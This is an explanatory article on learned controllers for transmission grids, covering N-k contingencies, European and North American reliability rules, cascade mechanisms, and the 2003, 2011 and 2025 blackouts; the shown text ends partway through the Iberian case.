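# Learned controllers for power grids under multiple outages and cascading failure

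## What is an N-k contingency, and how do grid operators prepare for one?

Learned controllers for power grids are computer programs that reconfigure an electricity network or adjust its power stations, using a rule learned in training rather than written by an engineer. Researchers test them mostly in simulators, and mostly on the task of keeping a transmission grid running while lines fail. A transmission grid is the high-voltage network that carries power from large generators to cities, factories and the lower-voltage networks that serve households. Its operators routinely plan for the loss of any one component. An N-k contingency is the loss of k components, where k is two or more, either together or too quickly for anyone to readjust the grid in between. Operators prepare for some of these contingencies, study some others, and leave the great majority unexamined. A controller that reacted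 well to situations nobody had prepared for would be most useful in the unexamined cases.

### How power moves, and what limits it

A grid consists of substations joined by lines. Inside a substation, the lines, transformers, generators and customers' connections meet at busbars, which are heavy conductors that work as junctions. Apart from a few special devices, nobody can send power down a chosen line. It divides over all the paths between producers and consumers, and more of it takes the paths with less electrical resistance to alternating current. In the simplest model, the flow on a line between substations i and j is

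$$f_{ij} = \frac{\theta_i - \theta_j}{x_{ij}}$$

where θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each end and x is the line's reactance. If a direct line has a reactance of 1 and a detour has a reactance of 2, then 300 MW splits into 200 MW on the direct line and 100 MW on the detour. Open the direct line and the detour carries all 300 MW at once. Working out voltages and flows for a whole network in this way is a power flow calculation.

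In a meshed network, the shift in flow reaches lines that look unrelated to the failure. *Supporting document to the CSA and RAOC methodologies* (2018), from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, gives an example in which one line carries 600 MW and another carries 30 MW. When the larger line trips, the flow on the smaller one rises to 60 MW. The smaller line picks up only 5% of the lost flow, a share engineers call the outage transfer distribution factor, but its own flow doubles. When European operators judge which outside equipment matters to them, they multiply this factor by the ratio of the two lines' ratings, because a small share of a large line's flow can overload a line with a low rating.

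The most familiar limit on a line's flow is thermal. Current heats the conductor, which expands and sags towards whatever is under it. Line loading, written ρ, is the flow divided by this thermal limit, so a line with ρ above 1 is overloaded. An overload takes time to do damage, so operators also define larger flows that a line may carry for a limited period. Under the European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/1485* (2017), usually known as the System Operation Guideline, they must also set limits for voltage and short-circuit current. Grids also have stability limits, because generators have to stay in step with one another. On some grids, they would fall out of step before any line reached its thermal limit. A power flow calculation alone does not reveal this loss of stability.

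Protection relays and human operators both enforce these limits, but on different time scales. A protection relay is a device that automatically disconnects equipment when its measurements cross a set limit. It typically clears a short circuit in a fraction of a second. It usually relies on measurements from one place and does not account for how the disconnection affects the rest of the grid, which is one way an outage can turn into a cascade. Human operators monitor the whole area under their control and respond in minutes. In the EU, they must simulate the contingencies on their list at least once every 15 minutes. If the results are bad, they take remedial actions. They can change transformer settings, alter the topology by switching lines or moving connections between busbars, redispatch generators (change their planned output), or disconnect customers, which is called load shedding.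 The European Commission requires operators to consider the risks of the remedial actions themselves, including short circuits caused by topology changes.

A learned controller would do the operator's part of this work or advise the operator. At each time step it receives an observation o, which includes line loadings, voltages, generation, demand and the current layout of the grid. Its policy, written $\pi_\phi(a \mid o)$, gives the probability of choosing each action a after observation o. The designers define a reward, which might increase with every step the grid stays up and decrease with the cost of redispatch. Reinforcement learning then runs the controller through many simulated days or weeks and adjusts the parameters φ to raise the expected sum of rewards. Which contingencies the policy can handle depends on which ones came up in training and how well it generalizes to the rest,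 and training does not produce a list of them.

### One loss, then another

Suppose three identical lines, each with a thermal limit of 500 MW, connect a region with many power stations to a city. When 900 MW is flowing, each line carries 300 MW and ρ is 0.6. If one line fails, the other two carry 450 MW each and ρ is 0.9. The link therefore has N-1 security, meaning it stays within its limits after the loss of any single component. If two lines fail together, the remaining line has to carry 900 MW, ρ is 1.8, and a relay or an operator will soon have to disconnect it too.

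The three lines in this example can physically carry 1,500 MW together, but the operator must limit the transfer to 1,000 MW to survive the loss of any one line, or to 500 MW to survive the loss of any two. Each additional simultaneous failure the operator prepares for leaves another 500 MW of capacity unused at all times, whether or not a line fails.

The timing of outages matters as much as their number. Suppose one line fails while 900 MW is flowing, and the operator then cuts the transfer to 500 MW by starting generators near the city. The two remaining lines carry 250 MW each. If either fails, the last line carries 500 MW, exactly its limit, and the link holds. Engineers call this sequence of a loss, a readjustment, and a second loss N-1-1. In an N-2 contingency, the operator has no time to readjust between the two losses, so the last line would be left with all 900 MW.

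A single event can cause multiple outages. Two circuits often hang on the same towers, so one collapse or lightning strike can take out both. A fault on a busbar disconnects everything attached to it. If a circuit breaker fails to open, breakers further back must open instead, which disconnects healthy equipment along with the faulty line. These common-cause outages are far more likely than they would be if the failures were independent, and European and North American rules treat them differently from failures that coincide by chance.

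The "N" stands for the equipment in service at the moment, so a line out for maintenance does not count as a contingency. European operators start their analysis from the grid layout with equipment on planned outage already removed. A grid can therefore meet the N-1 rule with several lines out of service.

### Acting before the fault or after it

Operators can secure a grid preventively or correctively. In preventive operation, they change the flows before anything fails, so that the grid would withstand a failure without further action. In corrective operation (European operators also say "curative"), they leave the flows unchanged and prepare a remedy to apply only if the failure happens.

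If the three lines in the example carry 1,100 MW, losing one would put 550 MW on each of the other two, a ρ of 1.1. A preventive operator redispatches 100 MW before any line fails and pays for it every hour. If each line can carry 600 MW for 20 minutes, a corrective operator can leave the 1,100 MW flowing, provided that a 100 MW redispatch is ready and takes less than 20 minutes to complete. This costs almost nothing until a line fails, but the corrective operator, unlike the preventive one, has to assume that the redispatch will work, that somebody will order it in time, and that nothing else will fail meanwhile. The redispatch also only brings the two remaining lines back to their limits, so the operator must then reduce the transfer further, to 500 MW, to make the link N-1 secure again.

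Learned controllers are mostly corrective. They respond to events on the grid after they happen, though designers could also reward them for preventive actions.

Some corrective actions must happen faster than a person can respond. For these, engineers install remedial action schemes, which the European regulation calls special protection schemes. Such a scheme detects a particular event and carries out a preset response. For example, if two lines of the three-line link open while 900 MW is flowing, the scheme might disconnect 400 MW of generation at one end and 400 MW of demand at the other, fast enough that the last line never overheats. When North American planners design a remedy for a weak spot, they may rely on automatic tripping of generators after single or multiple contingencies.

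Grids already contain automation that acts without human approval, and some of it even disconnects customers. These schemes are narrower in scope than a learned controller because engineers derive each scheme's trigger and response from studies of one event. Engineers can therefore work out beforehand what would happen if the scheme fired by mistake or failed to fire. The European Commission requires this analysis, and also requires operators to verify that a scheme has "comparable reliability" to the equipment's primary protection. A trained policy produces an action for any state of the grid, including states that nobody has studied. This coverage makes it attractive, but also makes both checks much harder.

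### The European operating rules

The System Operation Guideline defines three types of contingency. An ordinary contingency is the loss of a single branch or injection, such as a line, transformer or generator. An exceptional contingency is several simultaneous losses with a common cause. An out-of-range contingency is several simultaneous losses without a common cause, or a loss of generation larger than the reference incident, which is the biggest sudden imbalance for which the interconnected system holds its fast reserves.

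Every operator keeps a list of contingencies and must be able to keep the grid within its limits after any one of them. The list includes ordinary contingencies that could endanger the operator's area. It also includes exceptional contingencies that would have a high impact or that weather or operating conditions make significantly more likely. The list can therefore grow before a storm and shrink after it. Operators do not have to list out-of-range contingencies. They prepare for those with system defence plans, which are sets of emergency measures to stop a disturbance from spreading.

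"N-1" has a wider meaning in European law than in ordinary engineering usage, where it refers to the loss of a single component. The regulation defines an "(N-1) situation" as one in which one contingency from the list has occurred, and a single contingency can involve several components. If the list includes the loss of both circuits on a tower, an operator whose grid withstands that loss has satisfied the N-1 criterion with two circuits out of service.

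The same regulation uses the list in defining system states. A grid is in the normal state if it is within its limits and, after any listed contingency, would be within them again once the operator had applied the available remedies. It is in the alert state if it is still within its limits but at least one listed contingency would break a limit even after those remedies. It enters the emergency state when a limit is actually breached. The blackout state begins when an operator's area loses more than half its demand or has no voltage at all for at least three minutes.

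The regulation sets no fixed time limit for returning to N-1 security after a failure. After a listed contingency, flows may exceed the permanent limits only within the temporary overloads that the operator has defined for each element, and remedies must be ready and must finish within the time those overloads allow. The operator must also restore the normal state "as soon as possible", and the damaged grid must then be able to withstand every contingency on the list. This last requirement is the European counterpart of N-1-1. Operators need not meet the N-1 criterion during switching sequences or while they prepare and activate remedies. Unless a member state decides otherwise, they also need not meet it where the consequences would stay local.

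### The North American planning rules

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory reliability standards for the continent's large grids. Its standard TPL-001 covers planning decisions about what to build and prepare years ahead, while other NERC standards cover control-room operations. Version 5.1 became enforceable on 1 July 2023, according to the *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024) from Texas RE, which oversees compliance in Texas.

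NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements* divides planning events into categories P0 to P7. In simulations of every category, the grid must remain stable, with no cascading or uncontrolled islanding (the breakup of the grid into separate parts), and equipment must stay within its applicable ratings. The categories differ mainly in whether planners may cut off customers to meet these requirements, beyond those who lose power because of the fault itself.

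NERC's category P0 is the intact system. P1 is the loss of one generator, circuit, transformer, shunt device or pole of a direct-current line. Planners may not normally shed load in response to a P1 event, but NERC allows exceptions in limited circumstances, after a public process and up to 75 MW in the United States. P2 covers events such as busbar faults and internal breaker faults. NERC classifies these as single contingencies, although one event can disconnect several elements.

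The multiple contingencies begin with P3, in which a generator is lost, the operators adjust the system, and then another element fails. P3 has the same restriction on load shedding as P1. P4 is a fault with a stuck breaker, and P5 is a fault in which a part of the protection system that has no backup fails to work. For most P4 and P5 events, planners may use load shedding on equipment below 300 kV but not above. P6 is the N-1-1 case for lines and transformers, in which one fails, the operators adjust the system, and then another fails. P7 is the loss of a two-pole direct-current line or of two adjacent circuits that share towers for more than a mile. For both P6 and P7, planners may use load shedding at any voltage.

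If a simulation fails one of these tests, the planner has to draw up a corrective action plan, which might include a new line, a remedial action scheme or an operating procedure. Planners may count on switching and redispatch only if operators could complete them within the period for which the relevant equipment ratings hold.

NERC lists extreme events below the planning events. These include the loss of three or more circuits on one tower line, every line in a shared corridor, a whole substation, or all the units at a power station. They also include wide-area events such as wildfires, hurricanes, the failure of a large gas pipeline, and a successful cyber attack. Planners simulate the events they expect to be most severe. If a simulation ends in cascading, they must evaluate ways to make the event less likely or less harmful, but the standard does not require anyone to carry them out.

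The extreme list begins with a much simpler event, the loss of one element followed by another "prior to System adjustments". If two unrelated lines fail an hour apart and operators readjust the system in between, the event falls under P6, and the system must survive it. If they fail five minutes apart, before anyone has readjusted the system, planners only have to study the case, and only if they expect it to be among the severe ones.

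| Event | European Commission: operation | NERC: planning |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of one element | Must survive, if listed | Must survive, normally without load shedding |
| Loss, readjustment, second loss | Must survive, once the normal state is restored | Must survive; load shedding allowed if both are lines or transformers |
| Two circuits on one tower | Must survive when likely or severe enough to be listed | Must survive; load shedding allowed |
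| A whole substation or corridor | Same test as for two circuits on a tower | Studied only, if among the most severe |
| Two unrelated losses before readjustment | Outside the required list | Studied only, if among the most severe |
| Three or more unrelated losses before readjustment | Outside the required list | Neither, unless operating experience suggests the case |

NERC has since added a standard for extreme weather. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025), a presentation from the Texas grid operator ERCOT, traces it to a gap in TPL-001 concerning extreme heat and cold. NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events* requires planners to identify contingencies for such conditions and define how they will recognise instability and cascading. The standard changes the weather conditions used in planners' tests but does not require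 the grid to survive arbitrary combinations of outages.

### Why nobody can check every combination

The number of ways to lose k lines out of n is

$$\binom{n}{k} = \frac{n!}{k!\,(n-k)!}$$

A test grid with 186 lines, which is small next to a national network, has 186 possible single outages, 17,205 pairs, 1,055,240 triples and 48,277,230 quadruples. Each needs at least one power flow calculation, and the result holds only for one operating point, meaning one pattern of demand, generation and switching. If the wind drops an hour later, a pair of outages that was harmless may become dangerous.

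Checking all the pairs within the European interval of 15 minutes would take a manageable 19 calculations per second. The triples would take about 1,170 per second and the quadruples nearly 54,000. Checking the quadruples every 15 minutes for a year would mean 1.7 trillion cases. Faster computers are of limited help because the number of quadruples grows with the fourth power of the number of lines. A network with ten times as many lines has about 497 billion quadruples, roughly ten thousand times as many.

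Even these figures underestimate the computation required. They exclude generators and busbars, and they don't account for the order of the failures, which matters when relays and operators respond in between. They also cover only checking whether a combination is harmful. Finding a remedy means trying candidate actions on each harmful case, and checking stability means simulating the seconds after the fault, which takes much longer than a power flow calculation.

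In its guidance on coordinating planned outages, ENTSO-E acknowledges that operators cannot test every possible combination, and asks each operator to add those that experience has shown to be dangerous. Even for lists of single outages, it wants the threshold for including a neighbour's equipment set high enough to keep the analysis within its time limits. Planners also limit the number of operating points they study. For near-term steady-state studies, NERC requires peak load in two of the coming years and off-peak load in one, plus variations on these. Some methods can identify dangerous combinations without trying them all, but any such method can miss some.

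The number of possible cases is a good part of the argument for learned controllers. A trained policy computes a response to whichever case occurs, so it doesn't need a stored answer for each of the 48 million. But verifying the policy runs into the same problem, since testing it on every combination of four outages at every operating point is as impossible as preparing for each by hand.

### A fixed rule, or weights for likelihood and harm

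The N-1 rule has lasted because it is easy to apply and check. The work grows in proportion to the number of components, and nobody has to estimate how likely a failure is. When a simulation turns up a problem, the operator learns where to prepare a remedy. A regulator can audit the result because the grid either passes or fails for each component. ENTSO-E describes the rule as current practice on most of the world's large grids, with added checks for simultaneous losses that are likely and severe enough to matter.

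The case against it is that it gives every entry on the list the same weight. A well-kept short line on a calm day counts as much as an exposed one in a gale, and a failure that would darken one town counts as much as one that would darken a country. The alternative is to add up risk,

$$R = \sum_i p_i\, C_i$$

with p the probability of contingency i in the coming hour and C the cost of its consequences. Suppose a preventive redispatch costs €20,000 an hour and guards against a failure with a 1-in-10,000 chance of happening in that hour. If the failure would cause a €5 million local outage, the expected loss is €500 and the redispatch is a waste of money. If it would cause a €1 billion blackout, the expected loss is €100,000 and the redispatch is a bargain. The N-1 rule, applied strictly, demands it in both cases.

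Operators can also use probability to decide which multiple outages deserve attention. Suppose that each line on the 186-line grid fails once a year, at a random hour and independently of the others. Two lines will then fail within the same clock hour about twice a year, three about once in 73 years, and four about once in 14,000 years. An operator could reasonably ignore everything beyond pairs if failures were independent, but a storm can make many lines likely to fail at once. In one storm hour in which each of 20 lines has a 5% chance of failing, the expected number of triple losses is 0.14, about as many as in ten years of independent failures. The expected number of quadruple losses in that hour equals about four centuries' worth. High-order outages come almost entirely from common causes and from failures that trigger further failures, so a probability model that gets those links wrong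 will misestimate the frequency of such outages by orders of magnitude.

The best argument for keeping the fixed rule is that the risk of a rare combination of outages is hard to estimate. Its probability is estimated from very few recorded cases and its consequences from a simulation of everything that might follow, and multiplying the two compounds the errors. Probability-weighted methods seem strongest as a supplement, for deciding which multiple outages to add to a list that already covers single outages. The European provisions on exceptional contingencies are a rough version of this approach.

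European operators have also sought to relax the rule where it costs too much. ENTSO-E argued that a small chance of a power cut may be preferable to a remedy whose cost is certain. Its 2018 proposal would let operators accept some breaches of limits, provided that national rules permit it, every affected operator agrees, and the lost generation or demand stays below the reference incident. To check this, the operator has to simulate the contingency, apply the remedies, disconnect whatever is still overloaded, and repeat until the grid settles. For example, if line A fails and overloads B and C, and switching relieves only B, the operator disconnects C in the simulation and checks which customers lose power and whether anything else is now overloaded. If the simulated grid never settles, the operator is not allowed to accept the risk. ACER (2024), the EU agency for cooperation between energy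 regulators, has since amended the methodology based on this proposal.

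## How does an outage turn into a cascade?

A cascade is a chain of outages in which each one causes the next or makes it more likely. In the simplest kind, the rest of the equipment works correctly after the first failures. Power from the failed lines shifts to the remaining lines, relays disconnect the ones that are overloaded, and the power shifts again. Researchers mostly train controllers to prevent this kind of cascade. Other mechanisms can also start a cascade or speed it up. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025, for example, did not begin with overloaded lines.

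### Four lines and 600 MW

Suppose four identical lines carry 600 MW from a group of power stations to a city, and each has a thermal limit of 210 MW. In normal conditions each carries 150 MW. To find the flows after an outage without solving the whole network again, engineers use line outage distribution factors, written $d_{\ell m}$ for the share of line m's flow that moves to line ℓ:

$$f'_\ell = f_\ell + d_{\ell m} f_m, \qquad d_{\ell m} = \frac{p_{\ell m}}{1 - p_{mm}}$$

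Here f is the flow before the outage and f′ is the flow after it. If one extra megawatt were sent from one end of line m to the other, with m still in service, line ℓ would carry a share $p_{\ell m}$ of it.

The formula can be derived by keeping line m in the calculation and adding an imaginary transfer of Δ megawatts from one of its ends to the other. Line m then carries $f_m + p_{mm}\Delta$. If this flow equals Δ, the line and the transfer together exchange no power with the rest of the network, which behaves as if the line were open. Solving for Δ gives $f_m/(1-p_{mm})$, and line ℓ gains $p_{\ell m}$ times that amount.

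Four equal lines share any transfer equally, so every p is 1/4 and every d is (1/4)/(3/4), or 1/3. When one line fails, each of the others gains a third of its 150 MW and carries 200 MW, which is 95% of its limit, so the link is N-1 secure. If a second line then fails, the factors are different because only three lines were sharing the power. Now p is 1/3 and d is 1/2, so each remaining line gains half of 200 MW and carries 300 MW, or 143% of its limit. The original factors would give only 250 MW, because they assign part of each lost line's power to the other lost line.

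| Lines in service | Flow on each | Line loading (ρ) | Cut needed to get within limits | Cut needed for N-1 security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 150 MW | 0.71 | none | none |
| 3 | 200 MW | 0.95 | none | 180 MW |
| 2 | 300 MW | 1.43 | 180 MW | 390 MW |
| 1 | 600 MW | 2.86 | 390 MW | 600 MW |

With three lines left, cutting 180 MW would prepare the link for another loss, and North American operators have up to 30 minutes to do it. If they wait until a second line is lost, the immediate cut needed to keep the remaining two in service is still 180 MW, but most of the time is gone, because somebody has to complete the cut before the relays act. If nobody does, one of the two lines trips, the last line is left with 600 MW and trips almost at once, and the city loses all 600 MW.

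If line m is the only path between its two ends, $p_{mm}$ is 1 and the formula is undefined because its denominator is zero. The outage has then split the grid, and no other line can pick up the flow.

### How long an overloaded line stays in service

If no relay acts on an overload, the line stays in service until it sags into something and short-circuits. One 138 kV line in Ohio stayed in service for about 20 minutes at 160 to 180% of its normal rating, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the official report on the 2003 North American blackout.

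Overcurrent relays usually act sooner. Many have an inverse-time setting, which shortens the relay's delay as the current rises further above a threshold. NERC and FERC, the US federal energy regulator, investigated the Southwest blackout of 2011. They found that two transformers had relays with a threshold of 127% of the normal rating, carried about 130%, and tripped after 38 seconds (FERC and NERC, 2012). The owner had meant to set the threshold for a third transformer at 120% but set it at 207%, which kept the transformer in service for about four minutes longer. The time available to a controller therefore depends heavily on relay settings and any errors in them.

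A more treacherous device is the distance relay, the commonest protection on transmission lines. It divides the measured voltage by the measured current to get an apparent impedance. A short circuit pulls the voltage down and drives the current up, so a low result normally indicates a fault, and the lower the result, the closer the fault. But the apparent impedance is also

$$|Z| = \frac{V^2}{S}$$

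where S is the power on the line, and heavy load at low voltage lowers it too. In the four-line example, two outages double the flow on each surviving line. If the voltage also drops to 90% of normal, the apparent impedance falls to 0.81/2, or about 41% of its original value.

Distance relays have several zones. Zone 1 covers about the first 80% of the line and trips without delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a brief delay. Zone 3 reaches well into the neighbouring lines, as a backup if their own protection fails, and trips after one or two seconds. Because zone 3 reaches farthest, it is the most likely to respond to load. In the 2003 blackout, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force counted 14 important lines that tripped within five minutes on zone 3 relays, or on zone 2 relays set to reach as far, and all of these relays worked according to their settings.

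Equipment can also fail. That same afternoon, a circuit breaker at a substation in Akron malfunctioned, and the backup protection opened five more lines at once. A controller facing a cascade has to allow for outages that line-flow calculations would not predict.

### Voltage can fall or rise out of control

Voltage depends mainly on reactive power, the energy that passes back and forth between electric and magnetic fields in every cycle without doing useful work. Where reactive power is short, voltage falls, and where there is too much, voltage rises. A transmission line both produces and consumes it. Its net production is roughly

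$$Q \approx B V^2 - X I^2$$

where B measures the line's capacitance, X is its reactance, V the voltage and I the current. A heavily loaded line consumes reactive power on balance, and a lightly loaded one produces it.

In a voltage collapse, some lines trip and the others carry more current, so they consume more reactive power, in proportion to the square of the current. As the voltage falls, the lines and the capacitor banks that support it produce less reactive power, only 81% of their normal output at 90% voltage. Electric motors slow down and stall, and stalled motors draw still more reactive power. FERC and NERC found signs that a local collapse of this kind occurred in 2011 in the desert north of the Mexican border. Protection equipment there disconnected 444 MW of customer load in about a minute and a half, nearly half of it in the first ten seconds. In the 2003 blackout, the voltage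 in Ohio was low but settled again after each outage, so the blackout did not start as a voltage collapse, although it is often called one.

In an overvoltage cascade, by contrast, generators that were absorbing reactive power disconnect, and the voltage rises. Protection against high voltage then disconnects other generators. Some lines carry less power as a result and produce more reactive power, which raises the voltage again. Load shedding, the usual last defence, can make this worse, because it unloads the lines further and disconnects customers' equipment that was absorbing reactive power.

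### Frequency, oscillations and islands

All the generators on an interconnected grid turn in step, at a speed that corresponds to 50 or 60 Hz. When demand exceeds generation, the shortfall comes out of the energy of their spinning rotors, and they slow down. The frequency initially changes at a rate of

$$\frac{df}{dt} = \frac{f_0}{2H}\cdot\frac{P_{gen}-P_{load}}{S}$$

where $f_0$ is the normal frequency, S is now the generators' total rated capacity, and H is the number of seconds for which their stored energy could supply that capacity. Suppose the four lines in the example were the city's only link to the outside, and the city has 2,000 MW of generation running at full output with an H of 4 seconds. When the last line trips and the 600 MW disappears, a 60 Hz system starts to slow by 2.25 Hz every second. It would reach 57 Hz, where many generators disconnect to protect themselves, in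 about 1.3 seconds. Underfrequency relays have that long to shed roughly 600 MW of customers, when 180 MW would have been enough a few minutes earlier.

A separated area such as this city is called an island. Islanding can cause a blackout in part of a grid, but it can also prevent one. In 2003, most of New England and the Canadian Maritime provinces kept their power because they ended up in an island where generation and demand came back into balance.

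After a disturbance, generators also swing against one another. Some run slightly ahead and others slightly behind, and power surges back and forth over the lines between them. Each swing is normally smaller than the last, but on a heavily loaded or weakened grid the swings can grow. If each is 10% larger than the one before, they double in size after about seven swings. The growth continues until a swing triggers a relay meant to detect faults, which opens the line, or until the generators fall out of step.

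These mechanisms run at very different speeds, and large cascades often have a slow phase and a fast one. In the slow phase, the grid settles after each outage, and the next one comes only when a line has sagged far enough or a relay's timer has run out. This takes minutes, so an operator or a learned controller could intervene. In the fast phase, the next outage comes before the swings from the last one have died away, and only automatic protection acts in time.

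A learned controller could probably choose an action within a fraction of a second, but slow measurements and slow remedies would limit how far this shifts the boundary. Control-room measurements arrive every few seconds at best, and in some systems every few minutes. Many remedies take even longer. During the 2011 blackout, the power plants that California's grid operator called on needed 10 to 20 minutes to start.

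### North America, 14 August 2003

The blackout of 14 August 2003 affected an estimated 50 million people and 61,800 MW of demand in eight US states and Ontario, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Causes of the August 14th Blackout in the United States and Canada* (2003). It started in northern Ohio, on the network of the utility FirstEnergy. A 597 MW generating unit shut down at 13:31, and by 15:00 FirstEnergy was importing 2,575 MW, about a fifth of what its customers were using.

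Three 345 kV lines then failed, at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. They were loaded to 44%, 88% and 93% of their emergency ratings, and each short-circuited through a tree that had grown too close to the wires. Line loadings alone would have given a controller no warning of the first failure. The later failures show the transfer of flow more clearly. When the second line opened, more than 1,200 MVA shifted to other paths, and the loading on the third line rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating.

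The flow also moved down to the 138 kV network, where lines began to fail at 15:39. Sixteen lines eventually failed, cutting off about 600 MW of customer load in and around Akron. At 16:05:57 a fourth 345 kV line, Sammis-Star, tripped while carrying more than 120% of its rating. Its zone 3 relay had measured high current and low voltage and responded as it would to a distant fault, although the line had not touched anything.

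From then on, trips spread through Ohio and Michigan. At 16:10:38.6 the Cleveland area lost its last 345 kV link to Pennsylvania. Power for Cleveland and Detroit now had to come the long way round Lake Erie, and the flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW within a second. The Northeast broke away from the rest of the eastern grid and then broke up internally. By 16:13 more than 508 generating units had shut down. This fast phase took only a few minutes, after a slow phase that had lasted an hour.

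The best moment to act was just after the first line failed, when the grid was no longer N-1 secure and FirstEnergy had 30 minutes under the rules to correct this. The Task Force calculated that by the time the 138 kV lines were failing, redispatch alone would not have solved the overloads, and FirstEnergy would have had to shed 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron. It is less clear how late this would have worked. According to one passage of the report, 15:46 may already have been too late, but according to another, the same cut could have averted the blackout at any time before 16:05:57. In the model, the cut brought Sammis-Star down to 101% of its rating, which left it still slightly overloaded. FirstEnergy also had few breakers through which it could shed load remotely, so even if it had decided sooner, it might have had to wait for people to drive to substations.

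The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that neither operators nor automatic equipment could have contained the cascade after Sammis-Star tripped. But it also judged that automatic undervoltage load shedding, which disconnects customers when voltage falls too low, might have reduced or eliminated the later overloads if it had acted by 16:09:06. Northeast Ohio had no such system. The grid was still settling after each trip until 16:10:38, about four and a half minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, which was too little time for operators to respond but perhaps enough for automatic load shedding.

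FirstEnergy's operators knew almost nothing of this while it happened. Their alarm software had stalled shortly after 14:14, and the system had no alarm to warn them of the failure. Neighbouring companies telephoned about tripped lines, but the operators discounted the calls because their screens showed no trouble. The Midwest ISO, which oversaw reliability across several utilities, used a state estimator, a program that reconstructs the condition of the whole grid from scattered measurements. It failed because it had the wrong status for one line. An analyst corrected the status but forgot to switch the automatic runs back on. When a colleague restarted the program, it failed again because another line had the wrong status.

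A learned controller might have coped with the first failure, since FirstEnergy's computers generally kept collecting valid measurements after the alarms stopped working. The second would have been harder to handle, because a controller that relies on a state estimator for the network's layout fails when the estimator does or, worse, acts on a layout that is out of date.

### The US Southwest, 8 September 2011

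The 2003 cascade grew from several line failures, but the 2011 cascade started with one. At 15:27:39 a technician in Arizona skipped a step while isolating a piece of equipment, and a 500 kV line carrying 1,391 MW towards San Diego tripped. Eleven minutes later, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and Mexico had no power. The losses FERC and NERC list for the individual companies total roughly 7,800 MW. The same line had tripped that July without further consequences.

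Most of the lost flow moved to five 230 kV lines that enter San Diego from the north, known together as Path 44. Their combined flow rose from 1,293 to 2,362 MW, which gives an outage distribution factor of about 0.77. The other 23% flowed through lower-voltage networks in between, including that of the Imperial Irrigation District, a utility in the desert. This smaller share tripped two of the district's transformers within 40 seconds and a third at 15:32:10, followed within minutes by more transformers and a power plant near Yuma. Each loss pushed more power onto Path 44.

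Path 44 had an operating limit of 2,500 MW, and California's grid operator believed it had 30 minutes to bring the flow back below that limit. But an automatic scheme at the San Onofre nuclear plant would cut the path entirely if the current stayed above 8,000 amperes, equivalent to about 3,100 MW. No control room was monitoring that threshold.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards |
|---|---|---|
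| 15:27:39 | 500 kV line trips | 5,900 A |
| 15:28:16 | First two transformers trip | 6,600 A |
| 15:32:10 | Third transformer trips, local voltage collapses | 7,200 A, after a peak of 7,800 A |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers and a plant near Yuma trip | 7,800 A |
| 15:37:55 | A 161 kV line trips on zone 3 | 8,400 A |
| 15:37:58 | A remedial action scheme trips 432 MW of generation | 9,500 A |
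| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens a line to the Imperial district | 8,700 A |
| 15:38:21 | The San Onofre scheme separates San Diego | none |

The remedial action scheme protected the one transformer it was designed to protect, but it was disastrous for the region because it disconnected generators that were helping to supply the area Path 44 fed. In a simulation by FERC and NERC, opening the line without tripping the generators left 7,730 amperes on the path, just under the threshold.

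San Diego, Yuma and the Mexican state of Baja California now formed an island with far too little generation. Frequency fell towards 57 Hz in about a second. The Mexican utility's relays shed 512 MW of load, but about 590 MW of its generation tripped at almost the same time. By 15:38:38 the whole island had lost power.

Quick load shedding might have stopped this during the ten-minute slow phase. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected 240 MW in about two and a half minutes, but nobody asked it to. By simple proportion, 240 MW corresponds to about 620 amperes on Path 44. Shedding that much would have brought a current of 8,400 amperes below the threshold but left a current of 8,700 just above it, so the operators would probably have needed a larger cut or help from elsewhere.

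Operators could have intervened in a less disruptive way before anything failed. Forty-four minutes before the 500 kV line tripped, the Imperial Irrigation District's contingency software calculated that losing one of the district's two transformers would overload the other beyond its trip point. The operator was not looking at that display, and its alarms made no sound. FERC and NERC calculated that moving 600 MW of generation from Arizona to Imperial Valley, a substation on the route from Arizona to San Diego, would have limited the transformers to 111% of their normal rating after the line tripped and kept them in service.

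Each company saw only part of what was happening. The Imperial district could not see that the 500 kV line had tripped, and the California operator could not see that the district's transformers had. Several planning models had omitted these transformers because their low-voltage side was below 100 kV. Three seconds after the first outage, the meters on two of the transformers exceeded their range and stopped giving accurate readings. Any controller using those meters would have received false values for some of the most important equipment on the grid. Arizona's operators told everyone that the 500 kV line would be back within minutes, unaware that the voltages at its two ends had drifted more than 60 degrees apart in phase, too far for the relay to allow reconnection.

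### Spain and Portugal, 28 April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, continental Spain and Portugal lost their entire electricity supply. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW of demand and took 16 hours to restore it, while Portugal lost 5,900 MW and took 12 hours. A panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators published its final report on 20 March 2026. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), this was the first blackout on the continental European grid to involve a cascade of generator disconnections with rising voltage.

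The voltage in Spain had begun to vary noticeably around 10:30, and the grid later began to oscillate. The Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure and damped the oscillations, but their measures also reduced the flow on some lines, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within the permitted range. A controller that assessed the grid only by line loading would have rated this as an improvement.

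ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) describes several weaknesses in Spain's voltage control. Many wind and solar plants ran at a fixed power factor, so they absorbed reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A plant absorbing 20 megavars at 100 MW would absorb only 10 after its output fell to 50 MW, even if the voltage was already too high. Some conventional power stations absorbed less reactive power than the rules required. The upper voltage limit on the 400 kV grid was 420 kV in Portugal but 435 kV in Spain, which left Spain little room below the level at which generators disconnect.

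Operators could also connect shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some earlier, when the oscillations pulled the voltage down. At 12:32, only about 58% of the Spanish reactor capacity was connected. Operators had to connect the rest manually, and the voltage rose too fast for that.

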